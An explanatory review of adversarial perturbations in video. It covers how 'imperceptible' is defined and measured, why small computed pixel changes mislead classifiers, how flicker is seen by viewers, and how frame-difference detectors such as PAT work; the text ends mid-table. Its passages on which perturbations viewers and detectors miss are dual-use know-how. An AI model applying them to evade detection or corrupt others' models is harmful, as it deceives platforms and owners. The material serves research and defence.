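# Adversarial perturbations in video: what viewers notice and what models do

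## What a perturbed video is, and what "imperceptible" can mean

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to the pixel values of an image or video that causes a machine-learning model to give a wrong output. Two groups of researchers independently worked out how to compute such changes for neural networks and simpler classifiers in 2013, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) described what they believed was the first work of this kind on video in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. After they altered a clip of a crawling baby, an action-recognition network labelled it "playing basketball".

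Owners of footage use the same technique defensively. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways people alter their own pictures before publishing them, so that models cannot recognise, learn from or edit them. A protective perturbation is a change that an owner adds to footage to stop generative models from copying, editing or animating it well.

Attackers and owners usually want a change that people don't notice but that makes the model fail. Papers tend to call changes that people don't notice "imperceptible", a word that can mean at least four different things. Models can also fail in several ways, only some of which produce something a person can see.

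### Frames, pixels and levels

A digital video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In ordinary 8-bit video, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. The whole video is an array with four dimensions: frames, height, width and colour channels. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) used clips of 90 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels in three channels, or about 13.5 million numbers per clip.

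A perturbation is a second array that is added to the video's array. If x_t is frame t of the clean video and δ_t is the perturbation for that frame, the perturbed frame is x_t + δ_t, with sums below 0 set to 0 and sums above 255 set to 255. For example, a pixel with the values (200, 150, 120) and a perturbation of (+3, −8, +5) becomes (203, 142, 125).

Many entries of δ can be zero, or equal to one another. Wei and colleagues tried perturbing as few as one frame in 40. Pony and colleagues changed every frame but added the same three numbers to every pixel in a given frame, so their perturbation for a 90-frame clip has only 270 free values and is a tint that changes from frame to frame. In *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) add fine stripes to only the blue channel, mostly on faces.

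### The budget

The budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value in the array. Software commonly rescales the levels from 0–255 to 0–1 before a model receives them, so papers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level (0.39% of the intensity range), 8/255 allows eight levels (about 3.1%), and 16/255 allows sixteen (about 6.3%). *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people to pick out perturbed still images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) did the same at 8/255 and 16/255.

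The number given for a perturbation's size depends on the scale used for pixel values. The main network that Pony and colleagues attacked takes values from −1 to 1, so one level is 2/255 on that scale. They avoid ambiguity by giving sizes as percentages of the full range. The smallest cap in their comparison of several networks is 5%, or nearly 13 levels.

The budget limits how far any one value moves. It does not limit how many values move, where they are, or whether values in neighbouring frames move in the same direction, all of which affect how visible the perturbation is.

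### Scores that stand in for viewers

Besides the budget, papers report automatic measures of image quality, and three of them recur:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) averages the squared differences between clean and perturbed values and expresses the result in decibels relative to the largest possible value, so a higher figure means a smaller change.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical.
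- Learned perceptual distance, usually the measure LPIPS, passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses, with 0 for identical images.

None of these involves a test with people. Even what Wei and colleagues call "perceptibility" is an average of absolute pixel changes. PSNR shows the limitation most plainly. It equals 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference. If every value changes by eight levels, PSNR is 30.1 dB whether the change brightens the frame evenly or forms a checkerboard across it.

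The three scores can also rank the same methods differently. Hu and colleagues computed them for TaintedPixels, their own way of protecting face videos, and for four earlier methods:

| Protection method | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS over the video (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | 30.23 | 0.8923 | 0.1264 |
| CMUA | 37.43 | 0.9342 | 0.0527 |
| FacePoison | 38.34 | 0.9296 | 0.0092 |
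| FaceShield | 32.73 | 0.9349 | 0.1941 |
| TaintedPixels | 30.54 | 0.9103 | 0.0042 |

FaceShield has the best SSIM but the worst LPIPS, while TaintedPixels has the best LPIPS but nearly the worst PSNR. TaintedPixels' LPIPS is low partly because the method penalises LPIPS above a set limit while computing the perturbation, so that score should count for somewhat less.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) checked such measures against human judgement. Participants strengthened a perturbation step by step and stopped when a photograph looked just noticeably different from the original; 42 of the 68 passed the attention checks. The strength at which people stopped varied with the pattern, so the largest change to any value does not alone determine visibility. On a photograph of a cat, the median stopping point was 35 levels for a rectangle of 8 by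 12 pixels and 12 levels for a square 101 pixels wide.

Other pixel norms, which combine the individual changes into one number in different ways, fit viewers' responses no better. Viewers noticed changes to 288 randomly scattered red values at a median of 62 levels, but changes to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a median of 37, although every pixel norm assigns the two patterns equal size at equal strength. Neither structural similarity nor distance inside a deep network, a measure related to LPIPS, fit the responses. The study used three still photographs, so it gives no threshold for video, but it gives good reason not to assume that viewers will miss a perturbation because it has a small ε or a high PSNR.

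### Four claims under one word

An adversarial example does not have to be imperceptible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an adversarial example is defined by causing a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match. The stream has to get past copy-detection software, but its viewers will happily accept a cropped picture.

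For cases where an attacker or owner does need discretion, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an "indistinguishable" perturbation, which a person cannot detect by comparing the result with the original image, from a "non-suspicious" input, which only has to look real. *SoK* (2024) uses the same categories and treats strict indistinguishability as a target, with a looser notion of "stealth" for practical use. In video, either property can be claimed for a paused frame or for a clip in motion, which makes four possible claims.

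A viewer who pauses a perturbed video may not see the perturbation. They have one frame and nothing to compare it with, much like a reader looking at a figure in a paper. Wei and colleagues use printed frames to support their statement that the changes are imperceptible.

"Imperceptible" can mean that viewers don't notice the perturbation δ while the clip plays. They don't have the original to compare it with, but they can compare each frame with the one before, so any change in δ between frames can show up as flicker.

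"Imperceptible" can mean that viewers don't see the perturbation when the perturbed video is shown beside the clean original. Viewers can compare the two directly, so they may notice a faint tint that no one would question in the perturbed video alone. *IAP* (2025), a paper on hidden patches in still images, tested this by showing participants a clean and a perturbed image together and asking which was which.

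Or people may see the perturbation but not recognise it as tampering. Pony and colleagues expect that viewers will sometimes attribute the flicker in their attack to changing light or ordinary sensor behaviour. Tests of this claim measure suspicion. Hu and colleagues asked whether a video appeared suspicious or fake. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images with people, participants rate each image on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". A viewer who notices a purple cast and blames the camera would count as fooled in such a test, but not in a test of visibility.

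A perturbation can be impossible to notice in a paused frame but visible in playback. Suppose a clip shows a plain grey wall for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, with every value at 128. The perturbation adds two levels to every value for three frames, subtracts two for the next three, and repeats this until the clip ends. Its budget is 2/255. A paused frame is an even grey at 130 or 126, with no edge or texture to show that the wall's brightness has changed. In playback, the whole picture pulses five times a second, and the light from a standard display rises and falls by about 7%. Adding two levels to every frame instead would remove the pulse but leave the budget and the PSNR of each frame (42.1 dB) unchanged.

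Some evidence suggests that people would notice the pulse. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) reports an experiment with white LED lighting in which nearly all participants detected a slow alternation between two intensities in the ratio 1 to 0.97, although people usually miss colour differences that small when nothing moves. Participants saw reflected lamplight rather than a screen, so the result applies only roughly to video.

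Real perturbations behave similarly. *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery* (Passananti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) observes that when tools built for still pictures process each frame separately, they produce changes that are hard to detect on a still but flicker noticeably in playback. Pony and colleagues found that a smaller perturbation can even be more visible than a larger one. In one version of a juggling clip, the perturbation averaged 2.97% of the intensity range but jumped about from frame to frame. In another, it averaged 7.45% but changed smoothly, and they judged it less noticeable, though this was their own impression and not a viewer study.

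The instructions given to viewers matter too. In *When Agents See Differently* (2026), participants looked at a phone screenshot with a low-contrast change near the top. None of them mentioned it unprompted, but more than half could see it once they knew where to look, though some had to zoom in or raise the brightness. Researchers therefore have to make clear whether viewers didn't notice a change or couldn't see it at all.

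### What can go wrong in the model

A downstream model is any model that later receives the perturbed video. It may be a classifier, a video-language model (which takes video and text and answers in text), an editor, a generator, or a model trained on the frames. What counts as disruption depends on which of these it is.

| Disruption | What happens | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A classifier puts the clip in the wrong category | A word or a score, no picture |
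| Wrong description | A video-language model gives a false account of the clip | Text, which a person can check against the clip |
| Failed edit | An editing model does not make the requested change, or makes it badly | The edited video |
| Distorted generated video | A model that swaps or animates a face produces visible faults | The generated video |
| Badly trained model | A model trained on the frames learns the wrong style or content | New pictures that the model makes later |

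An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance. Either way, the video looks the same as before, and a person learns of the failure only by reading the output. A perturbation can also disrupt a model's training, which NIST calls poisoning. NIST distinguishes this from evasion, in which altered input misleads a finished model. Passananti and colleagues study a case in which someone extracts frames from an artist's video and trains an image generator to imitate the style. If the protective perturbation works, the evidence appears in the images the generator produces rather than in the video.

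Face-swapping tools give the clearest example of a perturbation with a visible effect. Viewers seldom found the protected videos of Hu and colleagues suspicious, but when common tools made forgeries from those videos, yellowish and purplish patches appeared on the face, and viewers usually judged the forgeries fake. The patches are faults in the model's output, so they are not evidence that anyone can see the stripes in the source video. An article that illustrates a protective perturbation with a ruined forgery therefore shows what the perturbation does to the output, but not how visible it is in the source.

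### Access to the model

In a white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box setting, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box settings in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

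Transfer is the effect of a perturbation on a model other than the one used to compute it. An attacker without access to the target model can compute a perturbation on a substitute and hope that it also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues point out that video owners are usually in this position, because they can rarely inspect the service that will process their footage. White-box success therefore helps a defender judge how bad an attack could get, but is little help to an owner who wants to know whether protection will work after publication. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing their stripes only from the video and limits on visibility, without a target or substitute model.

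With video, transfer can also fail because networks take inputs of different sizes. Pony and colleagues used a main network that takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and three others that take 16 frames of 112 by 112. They measured transfer among those three, but not to or from the main network, because the inputs were incompatible.

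## Why a change too small to see can alter a model's output

A classifier's output depends on every pixel value in a clip. A perturbation can shift hundreds of thousands of those values slightly, each in the direction that helps the attacker, so that their tiny effects on the output add up to a large one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set out this argument for linear models, which only multiply and add, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

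### Small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier computes the score w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n, where x_1 to x_n are the pixel values and w_1 to w_n are fixed weights. It picks one label if the score is above zero and another if it is below.

An attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score up, and the total shift is

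ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays at ε however large the clip is, but the number of contributions grows with n.

Random noise of the same strength moves the score much less. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, about half the changes raise the score and the rest lower it, so they largely cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical (root-mean-square) size is ε · √(w_1² + … + w_n²). When all the weights have the same size, the aligned change moves the score √n times as far as random noise typically does.

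A clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, has 602,112 values. An aligned change typically moves the score further than random noise of the same size by a factor of about the square root of that number, or 776. If random noise of one level typically moves the score by 0.01, an aligned change of one level moves it by about 7.76. For a single frame, which has 37,632 values, the factor is about 194.

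Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor for the clip drops to about 619. If only 100 of the values have nonzero weights, the factor is at most 10, whatever the size of the clip.

The factor also shrinks when the attacker can set fewer values independently. The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues, which tints whole frames, would have only 48 free values for this clip. If the weights have equal sizes and unrelated signs, most of the contributions within a frame cancel, and the best such tint moves the score only about 5.5 times as far as random noise. This may partly explain why that attack needed fairly large budgets.

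For small changes to a particular clip, a weighted sum can approximate how a real network responds. The weights are the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack that takes one gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method: δ = ε · sign(gradient). In their best-known example, altering pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit picture changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph.

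They also tested the point about random noise on handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by up to a quarter of the intensity range, which is plainly visible. A standard network misread 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training it on digits with random noise lowered the error only to 86.2%, whereas training on aligned changes lowered it to 17.9%.

### Where the linear argument is weak

The factor of 776 compares an aligned change with a random one. Whether the attack works depends on how the aligned change compares with the distance between two labels, which this factor doesn't measure.

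Tanay and Griffin (2016) based their objection on this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the picture gets larger, the ordinary score w·x grows in proportion to the number of pixels n, as the shift does, so the shift stays the same relative to the score. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s on 28 by 28 pixel digits and on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits, they needed an average change of about 16% of the intensity range per pixel at both sizes, even though the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

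Being linear isn't enough to make a model fragile, because a linear classifier can be constructed that has no adversarial examples. In one such case, one class of pictures has a black right half and the other a white right half, while the left half is noise in both. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so the only way to change its label is to shift the right half towards the other colour, which a person would see too.

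Deep networks seem to behave differently from these small classifiers. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that designers normally scale a network's initial weights by 1/√n, so a network with more inputs starts with smaller weights. The aligned shift ε · m · n then grows as √n, not as n. They proved this for many standard networks before training, then tested it in trained networks by enlarging small photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side. The gradients still grew with √n and the networks became easier to attack, although their accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Strong training against attacks removed the dependence on size, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

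The two results are compatible. A well-regularised linear classifier can spread one fixed pattern over more pixels, with each weight shrinking as 1/n, so that the effect of a small perturbation no longer grows with the number of pixels, n. An ordinary deep network doesn't seem to do this unless it is trained to.

Non-linearity is probably the lesser concern when perturbations are small. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one intensity level, the linear approximation predicted most of the damage. With larger changes, the gradient shifts along the way, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute it at each one.

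More recent measurements on larger pictures also suggest that the change needed to fool a network shrinks as picture size grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, trained separate networks at each size, and looked for the smallest change that fooled each one. On pictures of vegetable seeds, getting 90% of attacks to succeed against a ResNet-50 already trained to resist them took a root-mean-square change of about 4.0 levels at 64 pixels and 1.7 at 400. For an undefended classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it took about 0.34 levels at 64 pixels and 0.11 at 400. Changes that small might not survive in a real video file, which stores whole levels, unless they are concentrated in a few pixels.

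Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of large inputs or in how networks are built. Other studies have found a less consistent relationship between image size and robustness. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), robustness generally fell as images grew, but under most attacks it was also poor for very small ones. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives an example of images for which size and robustness have no fundamental link, and attributes vulnerability more to the data than to the number of pixels.

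All of these experiments used still pictures. Adding frames to a clip isn't quite like adding detail to a photograph, because neighbouring frames mostly repeat each other. In the closest comparison, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged photographs by copying adjacent pixels and still saw vulnerability rise. Their result makes it plausible that longer clips are easier to attack, but they didn't test this.

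### Real patterns that people ignore

The linear argument explains how small changes can add up, but not why a trained network would give weight to such odd combinations of pixels. Tanay and Griffin suspected overfitting. A classifier's boundary can tilt along directions in which the training pictures barely vary. This tilt doesn't reduce accuracy, but it leaves every picture close to the boundary.

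Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the odd combinations are useful. They define a feature as any number f(x) that can be computed from a picture x. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature that is not robust predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

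The main test in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used deliberately mislabelled pictures. The researchers took each training picture, say of a dog, added a small perturbation that made a standard network call it a cat, and relabelled it "cat", though people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing that helped it classify the clean pictures.

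| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most persuasive. With random labels, a little information about the visible object can leak into the perturbed pictures and help the new network. When every dog is labeled as a cat, learning from the visible dog would lead the network to misclassify real dogs, yet it still does far better than chance on real dogs and cats.

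This account also explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn some of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns should affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on perturbed pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those pictures.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single pattern for each of six networks. Each pattern shifted no pixel value by more than 10 levels, but adding it to new photographs changed the labels of 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. Patterns made for one network changed between 39% and 74% of labels on another. An attacker may therefore not need a new perturbation for every frame of a video.

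Later work has narrowed this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile patterns are entangled with features that people use, so they are less alien than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks on fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs, citing adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

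The patterns may also be of limited use. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that they help only networks trained on labelled examples. It adds that they can mislead standard networks on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that networks store more features than they have separate directions for, so the features overlap and small changes to several can disturb another. In toy models, changing the overlap changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that the second effect occurs because training against attacks drops fragile features, which raise the error under attack and interfere with other features.

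In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. The pictures varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Starting from noise surely contributes to that spread, but the noise needed strikingly little adjustment. Across 18 networks, the pictures for the more robust ones varied along fewer directions, but even the best network had about 250.

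Gorton and Lewis say there is no consensus on the basic mechanism, and that seems right. But the linear and fragile-pattern accounts are compatible. The linear account explains how many small changes can add up to a large effect, and the fragile-pattern account helps explain why trained networks respond to those changes and why different networks often respond alike.

### What the eye can pick up

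Vision scientists describe what people can detect in terms of contrast, rather than a sum of pixel values with fixed signs. Contrast is usually defined as (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min), where L is the light leaving the screen. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which a viewer can detect a pattern.

The threshold depends on how fine the pattern is, which researchers measure in light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field. People are best at seeing still patterns of a few cycles per degree, and under good conditions can detect contrasts of around half a per cent. They are worse at seeing very fine patterns and gradual changes across a large area.

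On a standard display, mid-grey stripes one level above and one level below 128 have a contrast of about 1.7%. A one-level change can therefore be visible, and viewers sometimes see single-level steps as bands in a clear sky. A noise-like perturbation is harder to see than regular stripes of the same strength because it spreads its contrast over patterns of many sizes and orientations.

Sen and colleagues' study of just-noticeable changes included two perturbations made by real attacks. On a photograph of a panda, people noticed the pattern from the fast gradient sign method at an average change of about 4 levels per value. On a macaw, they noticed a pattern from a stronger, many-step attack at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels. They didn't notice a gentle reduction in contrast across the whole macaw picture until it reached about 8.5 levels. Participants could go back to the original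 at any point, so they probably noticed smaller changes than a casual viewer would.

A pattern is harder to see on top of another with similar fineness and orientation. This effect, called masking, is why gravel or leaves hide noise that would stand out on a plain wall. A very faint background pattern, however, can make a similar one slightly easier to detect. Motion can also hide a perturbation, since fine detail blurs when it moves quickly across the retina. A cut to a new scene briefly makes viewers less sensitive too. But when someone's eyes follow a moving object, a pattern fixed to the screen slides over the object and can look like dirt on a window.

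### Flicker at 15 cycles a second

If a perturbation keeps the same pattern but reverses its sign at every frame, one full cycle takes two frames. At 30 frames a second, each pixel therefore flickers at 15 cycles a second. Over any two consecutive frames the changes average out to zero, apart from small effects of the display. They can still be visible, because the eye doesn't simply average at this speed.

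People are most sensitive to flicker in a large, bright, even area at roughly 10 to 20 cycles a second, where they can detect variations of about 1% under good conditions. A change at 15 cycles a second is therefore close to the hardest to hide. If a mid-grey screen alternates between 127 and 129 at that rate, the contrast is 1.7%. Because the switch is abrupt, the component at 15 cycles a second is a little stronger, about 2.2%. A change of one level either way is therefore near the limit of what people can see, and may be above it. Eight levels would give about 17%, which would be very hard to miss.

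Viewers are much less likely to notice fine patterns. In 1966, the vision scientist John Robson measured visibility thresholds for striped patterns that flickered at several rates, including 16 cycles a second. With slow flicker, his observers saw medium stripes better than coarse ones. With fast flicker, they no longer saw coarse stripes less well, but their sensitivity still fell steeply as the stripes became finer. A pattern that is both fine and flickering fast is therefore harder to see than one with only one of those properties.

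Stripes one pixel wide on a 24-inch full-HD monitor have about 19 cycles per degree when the viewer sits 60 centimetres away. If they flicker at 15 cycles a second, the contrast needed to see them is probably in the tens of per cent, so a change of eight levels might go unnoticed on mid-grey. The stripes are far easier to see when the video is enlarged. If a clip 224 pixels high fills the same screen, its one-pixel stripes have only about 4 cycles per degree.

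The eye follows rapid changes in colour less well than rapid changes in brightness, so a red-green alternation that keeps brightness constant can blend at a rate where a grey one still flickers. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames a second raises the alternation to 30 cycles a second, where people are less sensitive, although large bright areas can still flicker visibly. Eye movements make the alternation easier to see, because when the gaze sweeps across the screen, successive frames land on different parts of the retina and no longer cancel.

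### How variation over time affects both sides

The same choice also changes the effect on the model. If the model gives a pixel the same weight in every frame of the 16-frame clip, as when it averages the frames, the strongest perturbation is constant over time. A pattern that reverses at each frame has no effect on the score, because its eight positive frames cancel its eight negative ones.

If the signs of the weights are unrelated from frame to frame, the strongest perturbation has to change irregularly. Restricting it to a constant or alternating pattern leaves about 20% of the full effect.

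| Perturbation over time | Effect if weights repeat in every frame | Effect if weights are unrelated between frames | What a viewer may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pattern | 100% | About 20% | No flicker, but possibly a fixed film over moving objects |
| Sign reverses every frame | 0% | About 20% | Flicker at 15 cycles a second, clear if coarse and faint if fine |
| Any change from frame to frame | 100%, with a constant pattern | 100% | Irregular flicker, depending on strength and fineness |

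Even 20% moves the score about 150 times as far as typical random noise of the same budget. Real video networks fall somewhere between the two columns, and opposite changes in neighbouring frames rarely cancel exactly because of the networks' non-linear steps.

The calculation therefore predicts that a perturbation too faint for a viewer to see can still change a model's score by a large amount. This gap between visibility and effect should be widest for fine patterns that stay constant or change slowly, provided the model responds to similar patterns in successive frames. It should be narrowest for coarse changes in brightness at 10 to 20 cycles a second, which leave the attacker few values to choose and are among the most visible kinds of flicker.

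## What differences between frames reveal

A difference image shows the result of subtracting one frame from another, pixel by pixel. Subtracting the clean frame from the perturbed one isolates the perturbation, but this requires the clean video. Without it, a researcher can subtract the previous frame from the current one, but the result also contains everything that moved.

### Subtracting the original

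The clean-to-perturbed difference for frame t is

(x_t + δ_t) − x_t = δ_t.

Subtracting an original frame from its perturbed copy removes the scene and leaves the perturbation, except where clipping pixel values at 0 or 255 has reduced it. The two files must otherwise match exactly. Recompressing one of them adds compression errors to the difference, and a misalignment of one frame adds motion.

Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz (2018), in *Targeted Nonlinear Adversarial Perturbations in Images and Videos*, computed such differences for five clips they had altered to fool I3D, an action-recognition network. They used absolute values because an image can't display negative ones. The difference videos were nearly black except at pixels that conveyed the main action. In one clip, a red punching bag stood out because the perturbation had drained its colour, and I3D labelled the altered clip "breakdancing".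 In another, the red light on some coral and a diver's mask stood out.

Those difference videos show where the clips were changed and, to some extent, what the network relied on. But some of the altered clips were visibly blurred or faded, so a viewer wouldn't have needed a difference image to tell they had been altered.

### Subtracting the previous frame

A viewer or a video platform usually has only the perturbed file. The consecutive-frame difference is then

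(x_t + δ_t) − (x_(t−1) + δ_(t−1)) = (x_t − x_(t−1)) + (δ_t − δ_(t−1)).

Subtracting one frame of a perturbed video from the next gives the change in the scene, which includes movement, lighting and camera noise, plus the change in the perturbation. The result doesn't show the perturbation itself, only how much it has changed since the last frame.

Suppose a pixel on a still wall has the value 120 in every frame. A perturbation of +2, −2, +2 changes it to 122, 118, 122. Subtracting each frame from the next cancels the wall's value and leaves differences of −4 and +4, twice the size of the perturbation. If the perturbation is +2 in all three frames, the pixel is 122 throughout and both differences are zero.

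An irregular perturbation falls between these cases. If each frame's perturbation is drawn independently at random with standard deviation σ, the difference between two frames' perturbations has a standard deviation of about 1.41σ, because variances add when independent values are subtracted, giving a variance of 2σ².

Thakur and Li, whose detector comes up below, use a third kind of image, the transition frame. It is the average of the previous and next frames minus the current frame:

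(x_(t−1) + x_(t+1)) / 2 − x_t.

The transition frame has the value (122 + 122) / 2 − 118 = 4 for the pixel that goes 122, 118, 122, and zero for the constant perturbation. For independent random perturbations with variance σ², the two neighbouring frames contribute σ²/4 each and the current frame contributes σ². The transition frame therefore has a variance of 1.5σ² and a standard deviation of about 1.22σ.

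| Perturbation on a still pixel | Clean-to-perturbed difference | Consecutive-frame difference | Transition frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 in every frame | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| +2, −2, +2, and so on | +2 or −2 | −4 or +4 | −4 or +4 |
| +2 in one frame only | +2 in that frame | +2, then −2 | +1, −2, +1 |
| One level higher in each frame | Grows steadily | +1 | 0 |
| Independent random values | Spread of σ | Spread of 1.41σ | Spread of 1.22σ |

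Both methods that work without an original therefore expose perturbations that change over time but can miss one that repeats on every frame. The repeated pattern cancels out in the difference between two frames, even where the scene is moving, because it sits at the same place on the screen in both.

Slow changes nearly cancel too, so a perturbation can be missing from a transition frame but still visible in playback. At 30 frames a second, a tint that swings smoothly between +8 and −8 levels once a second changes by at most about 1.7 levels between consecutive frames. It contributes less than a fifth of a level to the transition frame, which is smaller than the error from rounding pixels to whole levels. On a large mid-grey area, a viewer would probably still see the picture slowly brighten and darken.

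### Telling a perturbation from motion

Any change between frames is suspicious in a video of a still wall, but most videos contain movement, which can hide a perturbation. Suppose the edge of a sleeve crosses a pixel and changes its value from 120 to 180, a difference of 60 between consecutive frames. A perturbation that flips from +2 to −2 reduces the difference to 56, and nobody could tell from that number alone that it would otherwise have been 60.

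The transition frame handles gradual change better than consecutive differences do. Suppose a soft shadow lifts and the clean pixel goes 120, 125, 130. With the perturbation +2, −2, +2, the pixel reads 122, 123, 132. The consecutive differences are 1 and 9, which look like uneven brightening. The transition frame gives (122 + 132) / 2 − 123 = 4, exactly what it gave on the still wall. It is half the difference between two successive differences, so a steady change cancels out. A sharp edge does not cancel out, so when the sleeve takes the pixel from 120 to 180 and it stays there, the transition frame still shows a change of 30.

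Camera noise is harder to remove because it also varies from frame to frame. If the noise has a spread of 1.5 levels and an independent random perturbation has a spread of 2, their combined spread is 2.5. In the transition frame, the spread is about 3.1 levels, compared with 1.8 for the clean video. One pixel isn't enough to detect that difference, but a detector can measure the spread very accurately by pooling tens of thousands of pixels. It still has to know how noisy that camera normally is.

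Movement causes the same trouble in detecting forged video. *GC-ConsFlow* (2025), which presents a method for spotting deepfakes, argues that natural facial movement disturbs plain pixel differences. The method therefore estimates optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture has moved, and shifts the current frame along that map to predict the next one. Subtracting the prediction from the actual next frame leaves the change that movement can't explain. *Video Forgery Detection with Optical Flow Residuals and Spatial-Temporal Consistency* (2025) instead subtracts one flow map from the next, which suppresses consistent motion much as a transition frame suppresses steady brightening.

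Both methods are meant for detecting forgeries rather than small perturbations, but motion compensation could in principle reveal the constant pattern that plain subtraction misses. Suppose the pattern is a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, alternately +2 and −2, that stays fixed to the screen while the camera pans by one pixel per frame. Motion compensation shifts the checkerboard along with the scenery, so the checkerboard in the predicted frame is one square out of step with the one in the real frame, and subtraction leaves differences of 4. In a still scene, the pattern would cancel as before. The method may not work on real footage, because errors in the estimated motion could easily produce differences larger than four levels.

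### The PAT detector

Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, used transition frames to build a detector for perturbed video. The name stands for pseudo-adversarial training, and the "pseudo" refers to the fact that the detector never sees a real attack while it learns. Training goes as follows:

1. Compute the transition frame for each frame of an ordinary clean video. At either end of the video, where one neighbour is missing, use the single neighbour in place of the average.
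2. Pick a noise strength σ at random between 0.0001 and 0.05, and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of that strength to a copy of the transition frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the top of the range is nearly 13 levels.
3. Train a small neural network to tell the plain transition frames from the noisy ones.

At test time the network judges each transition frame separately, and the detector calls a video adversarial if it flags at least three frames.

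Thakur and Li tested it on two collections of clips. UCF-101 covers 101 kinds of human action, such as playing the cello and hammering, and Jester covers 27 hand gestures. They used two attacks. A sparse attack by Wei and colleagues changed 9 of the 40 frames in a UCF-101 clip or 4 of the 16 in a Jester clip. A dense attack used a generative model to perturb every frame.

| Clips and attack | Frames detected | Videos detected |
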